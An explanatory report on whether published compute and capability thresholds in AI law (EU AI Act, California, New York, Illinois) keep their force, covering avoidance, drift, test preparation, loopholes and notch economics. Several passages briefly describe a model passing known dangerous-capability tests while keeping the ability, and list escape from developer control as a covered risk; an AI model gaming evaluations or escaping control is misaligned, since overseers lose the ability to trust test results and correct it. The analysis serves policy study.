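# Do published capability thresholds and compute limits keep their force in AI governance?

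## What the thresholds are and how they can lose force

A threshold in AI governance is a stated level that triggers legal duties or company safeguards once an AI model crosses it. Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer who uses more than the stated amount has to file reports, assess risks or publish a safety policy. AI companies have mostly based theirs on capabilities. A company's safety framework, its published policy on handling severe risks, describes dangerous abilities and the safeguards tied to each.

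These thresholds are public, so the companies they govern can learn the rules and comply with them. But a company that knows exactly where a duty begins can also try to stay just below that point. How much this matters depends on what exactly the company knows, and on whether the threshold would have lost force anyway for other reasons.

### Compute and capability

Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications that computers perform to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in operations per second, would be the speedometer reading. Even specialists can confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison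 of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines the FLOPs in legal thresholds as operations per second, but the laws count total operations.

For a standard language model, a rule of thumb gives that total before training starts. Each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) costs about six operations for every token, or word fragment, in the training data:

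training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 that the American states use.

The developer can do this calculation before buying any computing time, which is much of the appeal of a compute threshold. The threshold is a number, it applies before anyone knows what the model can do, and a regulator can check compliance afterwards. Because the calculation can be done in advance, the developer also knows early on whether a planned model will exceed the threshold.

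But compute is only a loose proxy for what a model can do, which is what worries lawmakers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* explains that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, while its practical abilities can improve suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The article concludes that a compute threshold should be used to select models for closer scrutiny, and should not by itself determine how dangerous a model is.

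A capability threshold is based directly on what a model can do. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) list the abilities they cover: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of the developer or user. Both acts leave it to the developer to define the thresholds at which a model has such an ability.

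A developer might set its threshold for cyberattacks at "the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help". Nobody can tell whether a model has this ability just by inspecting it, so the developer also needs a test and an evaluation trigger, which is the test result that counts as crossing the threshold. The trigger could be success in half of a set of simulated break-ins. Because the trigger is narrower than the threshold, a model can have the ability and still miss the trigger, perhaps because the simulated networks were unlike real ones or because the testers gave the model poor tools.

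### The lines in law in late 2026

The first working compute threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, which imposed reporting requirements on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025, but the number has survived in state legislation. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note on SB 315, points out that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in Biden's order.

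| Instrument | Line | What crossing it brings | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training content | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | As above |
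| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports; above the revenue line, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two lines as California | Much the same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines as California | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | First duties from 1 January 2027; published framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

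New York's and Illinois' thresholds are law but do not yet bind anyone. The New York State Senate's online statute book (2026) lists the RAISE Act's effective date as 1 January 2027, and the Illinois dates come from the act itself. For the European rows, The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties on general-purpose models still apply after the summer's amendments, which postponed other parts of the AI Act.

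Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in the three state laws "materially identical". New York's original act defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million in compute on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in all. The amended version uses California's revenue test instead, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also use the 10^26 threshold, and its sponsors were still rewriting it in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

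Revenue matters more in these laws than its place in the table suggests. Under the New York and Illinois acts, a developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP but earns less than $500 million must publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. Only "large frontier developers", those that also cross the revenue threshold, face civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties therefore depend partly on the developer's revenue, which is unrelated to the model.

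The European thresholds differ in legal form as well as in height. Under European Commission guidelines, 10^23 FLOP is a sign, to be read with what the model can generate, that a model is general-purpose. At 10^25 FLOP, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, though the developer may contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as subject to the stricter rules. This power is consistent with *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing, which describes the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The definitions in the New York and Illinois acts have no counterpart to designation, so a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside them whatever it can do.

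### Rule, measure and test

"Publishing the threshold" can mean publishing the rule, the measure or the test. The rule is where the line lies, such as 10^26 FLOP, $500 million or the description of a dangerous ability. The measure is the method for deciding which operations count toward the compute total or how to score a capability. The test is the particular examination, including its questions, timing and choice of targets. Speed limits work similarly. The limit is posted on a sign, the margin that police allow for error may or may not be common knowledge, and police don't disclose where the patrol car is.

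A published rule is less transparent than it looks when it is unclear how to measure what it covers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. The EU counts much more, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. New York and Illinois count the original run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but do not mention synthetic data.

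Suppose the developer of the model above, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, uses another 6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 10^25 on generating synthetic data. Counting only pre-training gives 3.6 × 10^25. Counting the phases that New York and Illinois name gives 9.6 × 10^25, and counting those on the European list gives 1.06 × 10^26. Only the last total exceeds 10^26, although the model and the published threshold are the same in each case. It is uncertain whether synthetic data belongs in the American total, and including it would put this model over 10^26.

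Current law already treats rules and tests differently, without using those words. The New York and Illinois acts state the compute rule in the statute and require large developers to publish how they define and assess their capability thresholds. For the tests, the acts require only summaries of the risk assessments and their results. Developers may also redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe what they removed and why. Illinois gives the independent auditor the unredacted version. However, the redaction clause covers the whole document, so a developer could in principle redact part of a capability threshold as well as the questions that test it.

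The effect of keeping a threshold or test secret also depends on who is kept from seeing it. Legislatures write compute thresholds, and companies learn them through publication. A company writes its own capability threshold and usually runs the test, so it knows both even if neither is published. Publishing them lets outsiders check whether the company keeps its word. A test is held out from the company only if someone else writes it and keeps the questions secret.

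### Four ways of losing force

A threshold loses force when it formally remains in place but no longer brings scrutiny or safeguards to the models it was meant to cover. This can happen through avoidance, drift, preparation for a known test, or revision by the threshold's author. Only avoidance and preparation depend on the company knowing the threshold or the test.

Avoidance means changing a model, a product or its accounting to stay outside a rule's scope. A company has to know the rule or guess it well, and to stay just under a threshold with any confidence, it also has to know how the threshold is measured. The drafters of the state laws seem to have anticipated avoidance. The laws count affiliates' revenue, so splitting a company in two does not halve the figure, and they count compute used for later modifications, so a developer cannot escape the limit with a short first run followed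 by heavy fine-tuning. Avoidance is hard to prove from outside because a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP looks the same whether the developer chose that size because of the law or because it did not have the chips and money for more.

Drift is the growing mismatch between a fixed threshold and the risk it stands for as technology changes. It happens even when everyone acts in good faith, and just as fast when the threshold is unpublished. Drift runs in two directions. In one, developers use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold catches more models, including some well behind the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

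Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below a compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held, a performance level that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about two and a half years. The estimate covers language models and image classifiers in general, and it may be a poor guide to any particular dangerous ability. Lawmakers can adjust a threshold to keep up, but how quickly they can do so varies greatly by jurisdiction.

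Preparing for a known test means shaping a model, or the test conditions, around the expected questions, which changes the result but not the underlying ability. On a test for dangerous abilities, the convenient score is a low one, so the worry is a model that refuses or fails the known questions but can still do the harmful thing when a user phrases the request differently. If the questions leak into the training data by accident, the error will more likely run the other way, and the model will look more dangerous than it is. To prepare deliberately, a developer needs to know the questions, or at least the kind of task and the date, because knowing the rule alone helps little. Keeping these details from the public doesn't prevent such preparation if the developer wrote the test.

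Revision by the author is the most direct of the four ways a threshold can lose force. Whoever sets a threshold can usually raise it, reword it or drop it. Executive Order 14110 lost its force this way when a new president revoked it, without any developer having to evade its threshold. Companies have the same power over their own capability thresholds. New York and Illinois penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer may change the framework and must then publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Neither state's act forbids loosening a threshold as such. Keeping a threshold secret would not prevent revision and would make it harder to notice, so publishing the threshold helps preserve its force here, if it has any effect.

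### Four positions

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what to publish. Some would publish the rule, the measure and the test, because companies cannot follow hidden rules and outsiders cannot check hidden tests. Others think publishing thresholds encourages avoidance, because a company that knows exactly where a sharp threshold lies can see how far it can go before extra obligations apply. A third group thinks drift matters more than publicity, because technical change will make a fixed compute threshold a worse guide to risk whether or not anyone tries to evade it. A fourth group would publish the rule but withhold the test, so that companies know what they must not build without safeguards but cannot practice for the test.

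## The case for publishing the thresholds

Most of the case for public thresholds comes from three works. Heim and Koessler wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Heim later co-wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds* with researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, so the two papers are not independent. The third work, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, is an essay from the AI news site Transformer. The essay responds to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had questioned whether regulation should depend on compute at all. He had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

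All three papers defend compute as a measure and assume the threshold will be published. The case for publishing it therefore has to come from the advantages they claim for compute thresholds, several of which disappear if nobody knows the number.

### Planning a training run

Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, so if they know the threshold, they also know which duties will apply. The AI Act relies on this. Heim and Koessler explain that a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model crosses the threshold or is going to cross it. A developer who didn't know the threshold could not meet that deadline.

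Knowing the threshold in advance also helps with safety. Because thieves can steal a model during training, a developer who expects to cross the threshold can tighten its cybersecurity before the run begins.

Small companies have a different reason to want to know the threshold. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and a compute threshold exempts companies whose models are unlikely to have such capabilities. Transformer argues that testing every new model instead would put many start-ups out of business. A secret threshold would bring back part of that cost, because a start-up that couldn't tell whether it was exempt would have to prepare for the duties anyway or risk breaching them.

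To plan, developers also need to know how to count compute. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little for pre-training, since the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. They care more about which phases count, and would include only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. That was a fair description of models in 2024. The choice of phases matters much more where reinforcement learning takes more compute than pre-training, as in the earlier example. The planning argument therefore supports publishing the counting method with the threshold.

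### The law against secret rules

Courts and legislatures have their own reasons for objecting to secret rules. The clearest European case began in September 2005, when security staff at Vienna airport ordered a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, off a plane because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. According to the European Court of Justice's *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009), a published EU regulation banned bludgeons, including baseball clubs "or similar instruments". The Austrian authorities believed that a later annex banned racquets, but the Commission had never published that annex.

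In *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that an unpublished annex to an EU regulation could not impose obligations on individuals. The court relied on the treaty, under which a regulation takes effect only after publication, and on the principle of legal certainty, which requires that people can "know precisely the extent of the obligations" a rule imposes and act accordingly. The court applied this to companies as well as people, and to amendments of a published list as well as new rules. On that reasoning, the Commission could not fine a developer for exceeding a threshold it had lowered from 10^25 FLOP without publishing the change.

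American federal law reaches a similar result by statute. Under the U.S. Code's *5 U.S.C. § 552 Public Information*, federal agencies must publish their generally applicable rules and every amendment to them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An agency may not use an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual and timely notice of it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The "Automatic" Disclosure Provisions of FOIA* (1992), a guide to the Freedom of Information Act, cites a case in which an appeals court ordered food stamp refunds because an agency had failed to publish. It also quotes another court's test, under which an agency must publish whatever people need to know "as a guide for their conduct", and a compute threshold clearly meets that test.

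Publication also helps the government enforce its rules. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States' reference page on the Federal Register Act, publication ordinarily counts as sufficient notice to everyone affected, so a developer couldn't avoid a published threshold by claiming not to have read it.

But the American rule protects the regulated company more than the public. Actual notice is enough, so an agency might satisfy this provision by writing privately to each of a handful of developers, without telling anyone else. A challenge can also fail for lack of harm. FindLaw's *Freedom of Information Act Guide, September 1998* explains that someone who challenges an unpublished rule must show that they could have acted differently had they known about it.

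The provision also covers only federal agencies, while the American thresholds now in law come from state statutes. It would matter if Congress let an agency set the threshold, as Biden's executive order let the Commerce Department do. Neither the European ruling nor the American statute covers companies' own capability thresholds, because those are company policy. Developers publish them voluntarily, or will have to under a state law such as New York's.

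### Checking companies and regulators

A public threshold lets people outside the government judge whether a company has met its duties, as long as they also know how much compute the company used. Many developers don't disclose this, so outside researchers estimate it. Their estimates are precise enough to identify a model far above the threshold, but not to determine which side of it a close model falls on.

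Cloud companies have better information, because they bill customers for the hours that chips run. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its rated speed, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The number of chip-weeks needed to reach the European threshold is therefore

10^25 ÷ (1.9 × 10^20) ≈ 53,000

That much computing would take 10,000 chips more than five weeks, and longer in practice, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed. A developer that rented 500 of them would need about two years. A cloud provider can confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design or training data.

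This check has gaps. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to confirm its account, and billing records show how long chips ran but not what they computed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes proposals for chips that could record and report their own use, which might close some of these gaps. For now, a regulator with access to company records can check far more than a journalist.

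Competitors have a particular interest in each other's compliance. Testing a model costs money and can delay its release, so a company that tests carefully may lose ground to one that doesn't. If both know that the same threshold applies to everyone, each has less reason to fear that a rival is skipping the tests. Heim and Koessler briefly suggest that outside verification of compute could support commitments between companies and even between states, and a company can prove how much compute it used without revealing how it built the model. But they warn that publishing capability results might expose a company's technical progress and intensify competition.

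The revenue test in the American state laws weakens this assurance, because two developers above the same compute threshold can have different duties. But the rules are public, so each developer at least knows what the other is required to do.

Publishing the threshold also restrains the regulator. If the threshold were secret, an official could raise it shortly before a favoured company released a model, and competitors could not find out. A published threshold has to be changed publicly. The European Commission must amend the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and an American agency would normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments.

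*The Role of Compute Thresholds* warns that regulators may need to move faster than this. It suggests, among other things, that Congress let an agency put a new threshold into force first and take comments afterwards, which would save time and still keep the change public. But a regulator could show favouritism in other ways. For example, the Commission decides case by case whether to designate a model below the threshold, and whether to accept a developer's claim that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

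A rule can also be public and still leave companies unsure where the threshold is. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that moves automatically, for instance one set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. Nobody could calculate that threshold unless the developer of the largest model disclosed how much compute it had used.

### Why compute might withstand publicity

Many measures become less useful once people know that something depends on them, because people start optimizing for the measure itself. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is relatively resistant to this. With a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model than it wanted, and that model should also be less dangerous.

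They compare compute with other measures that a regulator might use. Their ratings include these:

| Measure | Link to risk | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training? | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | Medium | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Low to medium | No | Medium |
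| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Heim and Koessler call this a first-pass ranking, and the ratings are their own judgments, but the reasoning is clear. A developer can remove parameters from a finished model without necessarily making it less capable, but can't undo operations its chips have already performed.

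The expense of training also makes outright concealment less likely. At the optimistic rental price Heim and Koessler assume, compute costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and any other computing. Transformer argues that it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lying to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. That seems right about fraud, but the argument doesn't cover a company that honestly reports a total just under the threshold.

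The claim that less compute means a weaker model also holds only while training methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler class improvements in those methods as natural progress, not circumvention. The distinction is fair to developers, but a regulator who misses a dangerous model has the same problem either way. Transformer concedes that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 may have made training compute a weaker guide to ability. It suggests counting reinforcement learning, or even the compute models use when answering, or adding a clause for models of similar capability, though it admits the clause would be "a bit of a fudge".

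### A filter for scrutiny

Compute is only a loose proxy for risk, so Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results, rather than the amount of compute, should determine which safeguards the model needs.

They reason that a crude measure can justify duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, while expensive or lasting duties need a more precise one. For example, a developer might have to protect a large model against theft as a precaution, but should be able to relax that protection if tests show that the model is harmless. Similarly, the EU already requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the systemic risks they create, and the number of users doesn't show what those risks are.

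Transformer proposes the same two stages and gives an example from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. A government would set the threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and that expected for its successor, and test every model above it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the government could raise the threshold for the next generation.

Publishing a compute threshold is less risky if the threshold works only as a filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. A company gains little by staying below the threshold if crossing it brings only a notification and some tests, but it gains more as the law adds requirements. Current laws require somewhat more than Heim and Koessler's filter would. Illinois requires a yearly audit, and the AI Act requires companies to mitigate risks, although Heim and Koessler argue that the act's codes of practice can match the measures to test results. The case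 for publishing is therefore stronger for their filter than for laws that require more.

### How much of this applies to test questions

Most of these arguments are weaker for publishing the questions in a capability test. A developer needs to know that a model able to give expert help with biological weapons will require safeguards, and what those safeguards are. It can plan for this without seeing the test questions.

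The aviation rules in the Heinrich case made a similar distinction. The published regulation described in general terms what passengers could not carry, but the performance criteria and acceptance tests for security equipment were secret, and authorities could share them only with parties who needed to know them. The European Court of Justice found that the list of banned articles belonged to none of the secret categories, so the Commission had no right to treat changes to it as confidential. Under American law, too, an agency may withhold even material it would normally have to publish if one of the act's exemptions covers it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice guide.

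The need for legal certainty still gives regulators some reason to publish the thresholds. If a result on a secret test could trigger a legal duty, a developer might reasonably object that it could not have foreseen the duty. Capabilities are hard to predict in any case, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out that developers can measure them reliably only after training. A regulator could answer much of the objection by publishing the abilities it tests for, the scoring method and the result that crosses the threshold. Publishing the questions as well would mainly help developers prepare for them.

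A better argument for disclosure is that it allows outside checks and helps ensure equal treatment. Outsiders can't repeat a test they have never seen, and a regulator could give a favoured company an easier version. But an independent auditor who saw the questions could guard against both problems without making the questions public. Competitors also need to know that their models face the same test, and the auditor could confirm this.

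The argument that compute thresholds still work when published doesn't apply to capability tests, because preparing for a known test can change the score without changing the ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* and Heim and Koessler both warn of this, and the latter add that companies could choose which evaluations to run. The main defenders of public compute thresholds thus give a good reason to keep test questions private.

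## The case that a published line invites avoidance

A developer that knows a compute threshold can design a model to fall just under it, report the total honestly and avoid the obligations the threshold triggers. The Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds give developers a reason to use less compute just to avoid extra scrutiny. How serious this is depends on what a developer gives up by staying under the threshold and on how much of its actual compute the law counts.

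### Goodhart's law

The objection is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that when central banks adopted monetary measures as targets, the link between the chosen measure and inflation broke down in most cases. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts this history and gives the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which dates from 1997.

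A published compute threshold could make training compute a less reliable guide to a model's capability. Developers mostly choose how much compute to use according to how good a model they want, so a regulator can roughly predict capability from the total. Once some developers also try to stay under 10^26 FLOP to avoid the duties that apply above it, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP could be either a modest one or a strong one whose developer was avoiding those duties.

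El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from Goodhart's law depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. Under their weak form of the law, pushing the measure further is useless, while under the strong form it does harm. The strong form is more likely when the gap between measure and goal is long-tailed, meaning that extreme mismatches are not so rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal and find that the nature of the effect stays the same as long as extreme values of both are rare. People sometimes state the law without such conditions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, quote a version by Jón Danielsson in which any statistical relationship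 breaks down once policy relies on it.

A compute threshold is worrying when a model uses little compute but could do great harm. If such models are rare and only slightly more dangerous than expected from their compute, a regulator loses little when developers keep models just below the threshold. But these proofs concern someone who pushes a measure as far as possible, whereas a developer only has to get under a fixed number, and will do so if that costs less than complying with the duties.

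### What a developer gives up by staying below

Economists call a threshold a notch if crossing it brings a sudden jump in cost. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) models such jumps to study Pakistan's income tax, in which moving into a higher bracket raised the rate on a person's whole income. A similar model works for compute limits.

Let C be the compute of a training run in units of 10^26 FLOP, so that the American threshold lies at C = 1. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute is worth v dollars to the developer and that each unit costs k dollars. If we count value from that of a model exactly at the threshold, the developer's profit before any legal duties is

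profit = v · log10(C) − kC

The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. The developer adds compute until the next unit is worth only what it costs. That happens when v/(C · ln 10) = k, which gives the preferred run:

C* = v / (k · ln 10)

A developer whose C* is above 1 can train the model it wants and accept the duties, or cut the run to C = 1. Subtracting the profit at 1 from the profit at C* gives what it loses by cutting:

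loss = kC*(ln C* − 1 + 1/C*)

The following figures use k = $200 million. They are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

| Preferred run, C* | Loss from cutting to C = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | $1.0 million |
| 1.2 | $3.8 million |
| 1.5 | $22 million |
| 2 | $77 million |
| 3 | $259 million |

A developer loses little by slightly shrinking a training run to stay under a compute threshold, because the last operations in a well-planned run are worth barely more than they cost. If the planned run is twice as far above the threshold, the developer loses roughly four times as much by shrinking it.

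Now suppose the duties cost $10 million. A developer with C* = 1.2 would save about $6 million by cutting its run to the threshold, while one with C* = 1.5 would lose $12 million more than it saved. The break-even point is about C* = 1.33. Developers between 1 and 1.33 would move down to the threshold, and those above 1.33 would not cut their runs. A regulator who plotted all the training runs would see a cluster at 1 and an empty stretch from there to 1.33. Kleven and Waseem call the cluster "excess bunching" and the empty stretch "missing mass" in the journal version of their paper, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*.

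The result depends heavily on how much the duty costs, which nobody knows well. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, or add up to 17% to development costs. Neither figure is specific to frontier models. In the example, a duty costing half a million dollars would move only developers with C* up to 1.07. A duty costing 17% of $200 million, or $34 million, would move those with C* up to 1.64. Any delay to the model's release would add to the cost, and could easily cost more than the paperwork.

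Cheaper compute also makes avoidance more attractive. If a run at the threshold costs $100 million instead of $200 million, the same $10 million duty leads developers to shrink planned runs of up to 1.48 times the threshold to stay below it.

Even so, a developer at the frontier has little reason to shrink its model. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, a developer that prefers 1.3 units this year will prefer 5.2 next year. Staying at the threshold would then cost it about $875 million at the same prices. A company might therefore avoid the threshold this way for one generation of models, but it could hardly sustain a frontier business by doing so. Models kept under the threshold are more likely to come from second-tier developers, though some may still be dangerous.

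Real companies may also respond less neatly than the model predicts. In Pakistan, some people earned just above a tax notch and could have had both more money and more leisure by earning less. Kleven and Waseem found that about 90% of the wage earners in that position, and 50 to 80% of the self-employed, stayed where they were. They attribute this mostly to inattention and poor knowledge of the tax rules. A company that spends $200 million on a training run and has lawyers to advise it should be less prone to either. But its engineers can't always hit an exact total, so it would probably leave a margin below the threshold and give up somewhat more compute to avoid it.

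### Hiding the number, or removing the jump

Suppose the regulator keeps the threshold at C = 1 but doesn't publish it. Developers know only that it lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and consider every value in that range equally likely. Each extra unit of compute then raises the chance of crossing the threshold by 50 percentage points, which adds $5 million to the expected cost of a $10 million duty. The developer plans as if compute cost $205 million per unit instead of $200 million, and reduces its preferred training run by 2.4%, for example from 1.2 units to 1.17.

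When the threshold is secret, developers don't cluster at 1 unit because they don't know that it matters. The company at 1.17 stays above the threshold, so the regulator catches a model that it would have missed under a published rule. This is an advantage of secrecy, though in the example it affects only developers that would have preferred between about 1.03 and 1.33 units.

A secret threshold would also not stay secret. The first company to face duties for a model at 1.17 would learn that the threshold is no higher than that, and later cases would narrow the range further. Developers could not plan for their duties, and the European Court of Justice's ruling in the Heinrich case would make a secret threshold hard to enforce in the EU.

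A legislature could get the same smoothing without secrecy by letting the duty rise gradually. If the duty's cost rose evenly from zero at 0.5 units to $10 million at 2.5 units, each extra unit would again add $5 million. Developers would again cut their runs by 2.4%, and they would have no particular reason to stop at 1 unit.

A kink is a point where only the rate of increase changes, and it gives people a much weaker reason to adjust than a notch does. Kleven and Waseem could compare the two because a 2008 tax reform in Pakistan let wage earners choose a schedule without jumps. The clusters at the old notches disappeared, and any clusters at the new kinks were too small to be statistically significant.

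Legal duties are harder to phase in than a tax, because a company either commissions an audit or doesn't. But a legislature could require notification at one level, testing at a higher level and an audit at a third, higher level. If it split the $10 million duty into four equal steps, a step at C = 1 would lead only developers who would otherwise be between 1 and about 1.16 to stay below it, and they would avoid only a quarter of the duties.

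The European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold has a similar effect. A developer that thinks designation is as likely as not expects to save only $5 million by cutting its training run to the threshold. This lowers the break-even point from 1.33 to 1.23 without changing the published threshold.

### What legal definitions count and omit

So far, the only way to get under the threshold has been to train a smaller model. Avoidance is much cheaper if the developer can keep most of its compute and the law counts only part of it. The developer with C* = 3 would lose $259 million by cutting its run to 1. If the legal definition left out half of its compute, it could use 2 units, report 1 and lose only $43 million.

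In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine where definitions leave gaps. They aim to repair thresholds, not abolish them, and Pistillo also co-wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds*. They compare Executive Order 14110, which was still in force when they wrote, with the AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047.

| Source of extra capability | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | Proposed repair |
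|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Unclear | Probably counts it | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing an earlier model as a teacher | Not addressed | Not addressed | Apply the duties if the teacher crossed the threshold, or lower the threshold about tenfold |
| Expanding a trained model with new parameters | Unclear whether both stages count | Probably counts both stages but ignores the saving | Lower the threshold to reflect a saving of 20–76% |
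| Spending more compute on each answer | Not counted | Not counted | Convert the excess into training compute and add it |

The newer American laws address part of this problem. New York and Illinois count the compute used for later modifications to a model, which probably include the second stage of training an expanded model as well as fine-tuning. Neither act mentions the compute used to train a teacher model or the compute a model uses when people run it.

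#### Fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos don't want to count all fine-tuning, because most of it is small and there is too much of it to track. More than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models were already online when they wrote. Heim and Koessler, who would count only pre-training, similarly worry that regulators would otherwise have to keep remeasuring models.

The 15% rule is based on *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study of how language models improve with scale. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate from its data that a model needs about 14.4% more training compute to reduce its prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement they can reliably distinguish from noise. They round this up to 15%. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $100 million. Fine-tuning with 15% of that compute would cost $15 million, so the rule would spare small organisations.

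But the calculation treats fine-tuning as if it were more of the original training, and some kinds of fine-tuning improve a model far more per operation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77%, although o1 also spends longer on each answer. Epoch AI thinks the added reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original compute, so a 15% rule would not have covered it.

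The rule would also create a notch. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If fine-tuning uses just under 15% of that amount, the model's legal total stays at 9 × 10^25, but at just over 15% the total jumps to about 1.04 × 10^26 and the model crosses the American threshold. Adding all the compute together, as New York and Illinois do, avoids that jump but requires more record-keeping.

#### Model reuse and expansion

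A developer can train a new model partly on the outputs of an earlier one, a method called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos group this with two related reinforcement learning methods and estimate that such reuse can cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to about ten. If the law counts only the new model's training, the total leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities.

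Their simpler fix is to apply the duties whenever the teacher model was above the threshold, even if its developer never released it. This requires no estimate of how much compute the developer saved. The alternative is to lower the threshold for reused models to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU, which depends heavily on the assumption of a tenfold saving. The savings in their examples vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of only 2.5, while another model needed 50 times less. A single adjustment would therefore be too strict for some models and too lenient for others.

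Their proposed threshold for expanded models has the same problem. It would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 if lawmakers assume the largest saving in compute. At the lower threshold, an expanded model that saved only 20% would face duties at a much lower level of ability than a model trained from scratch.

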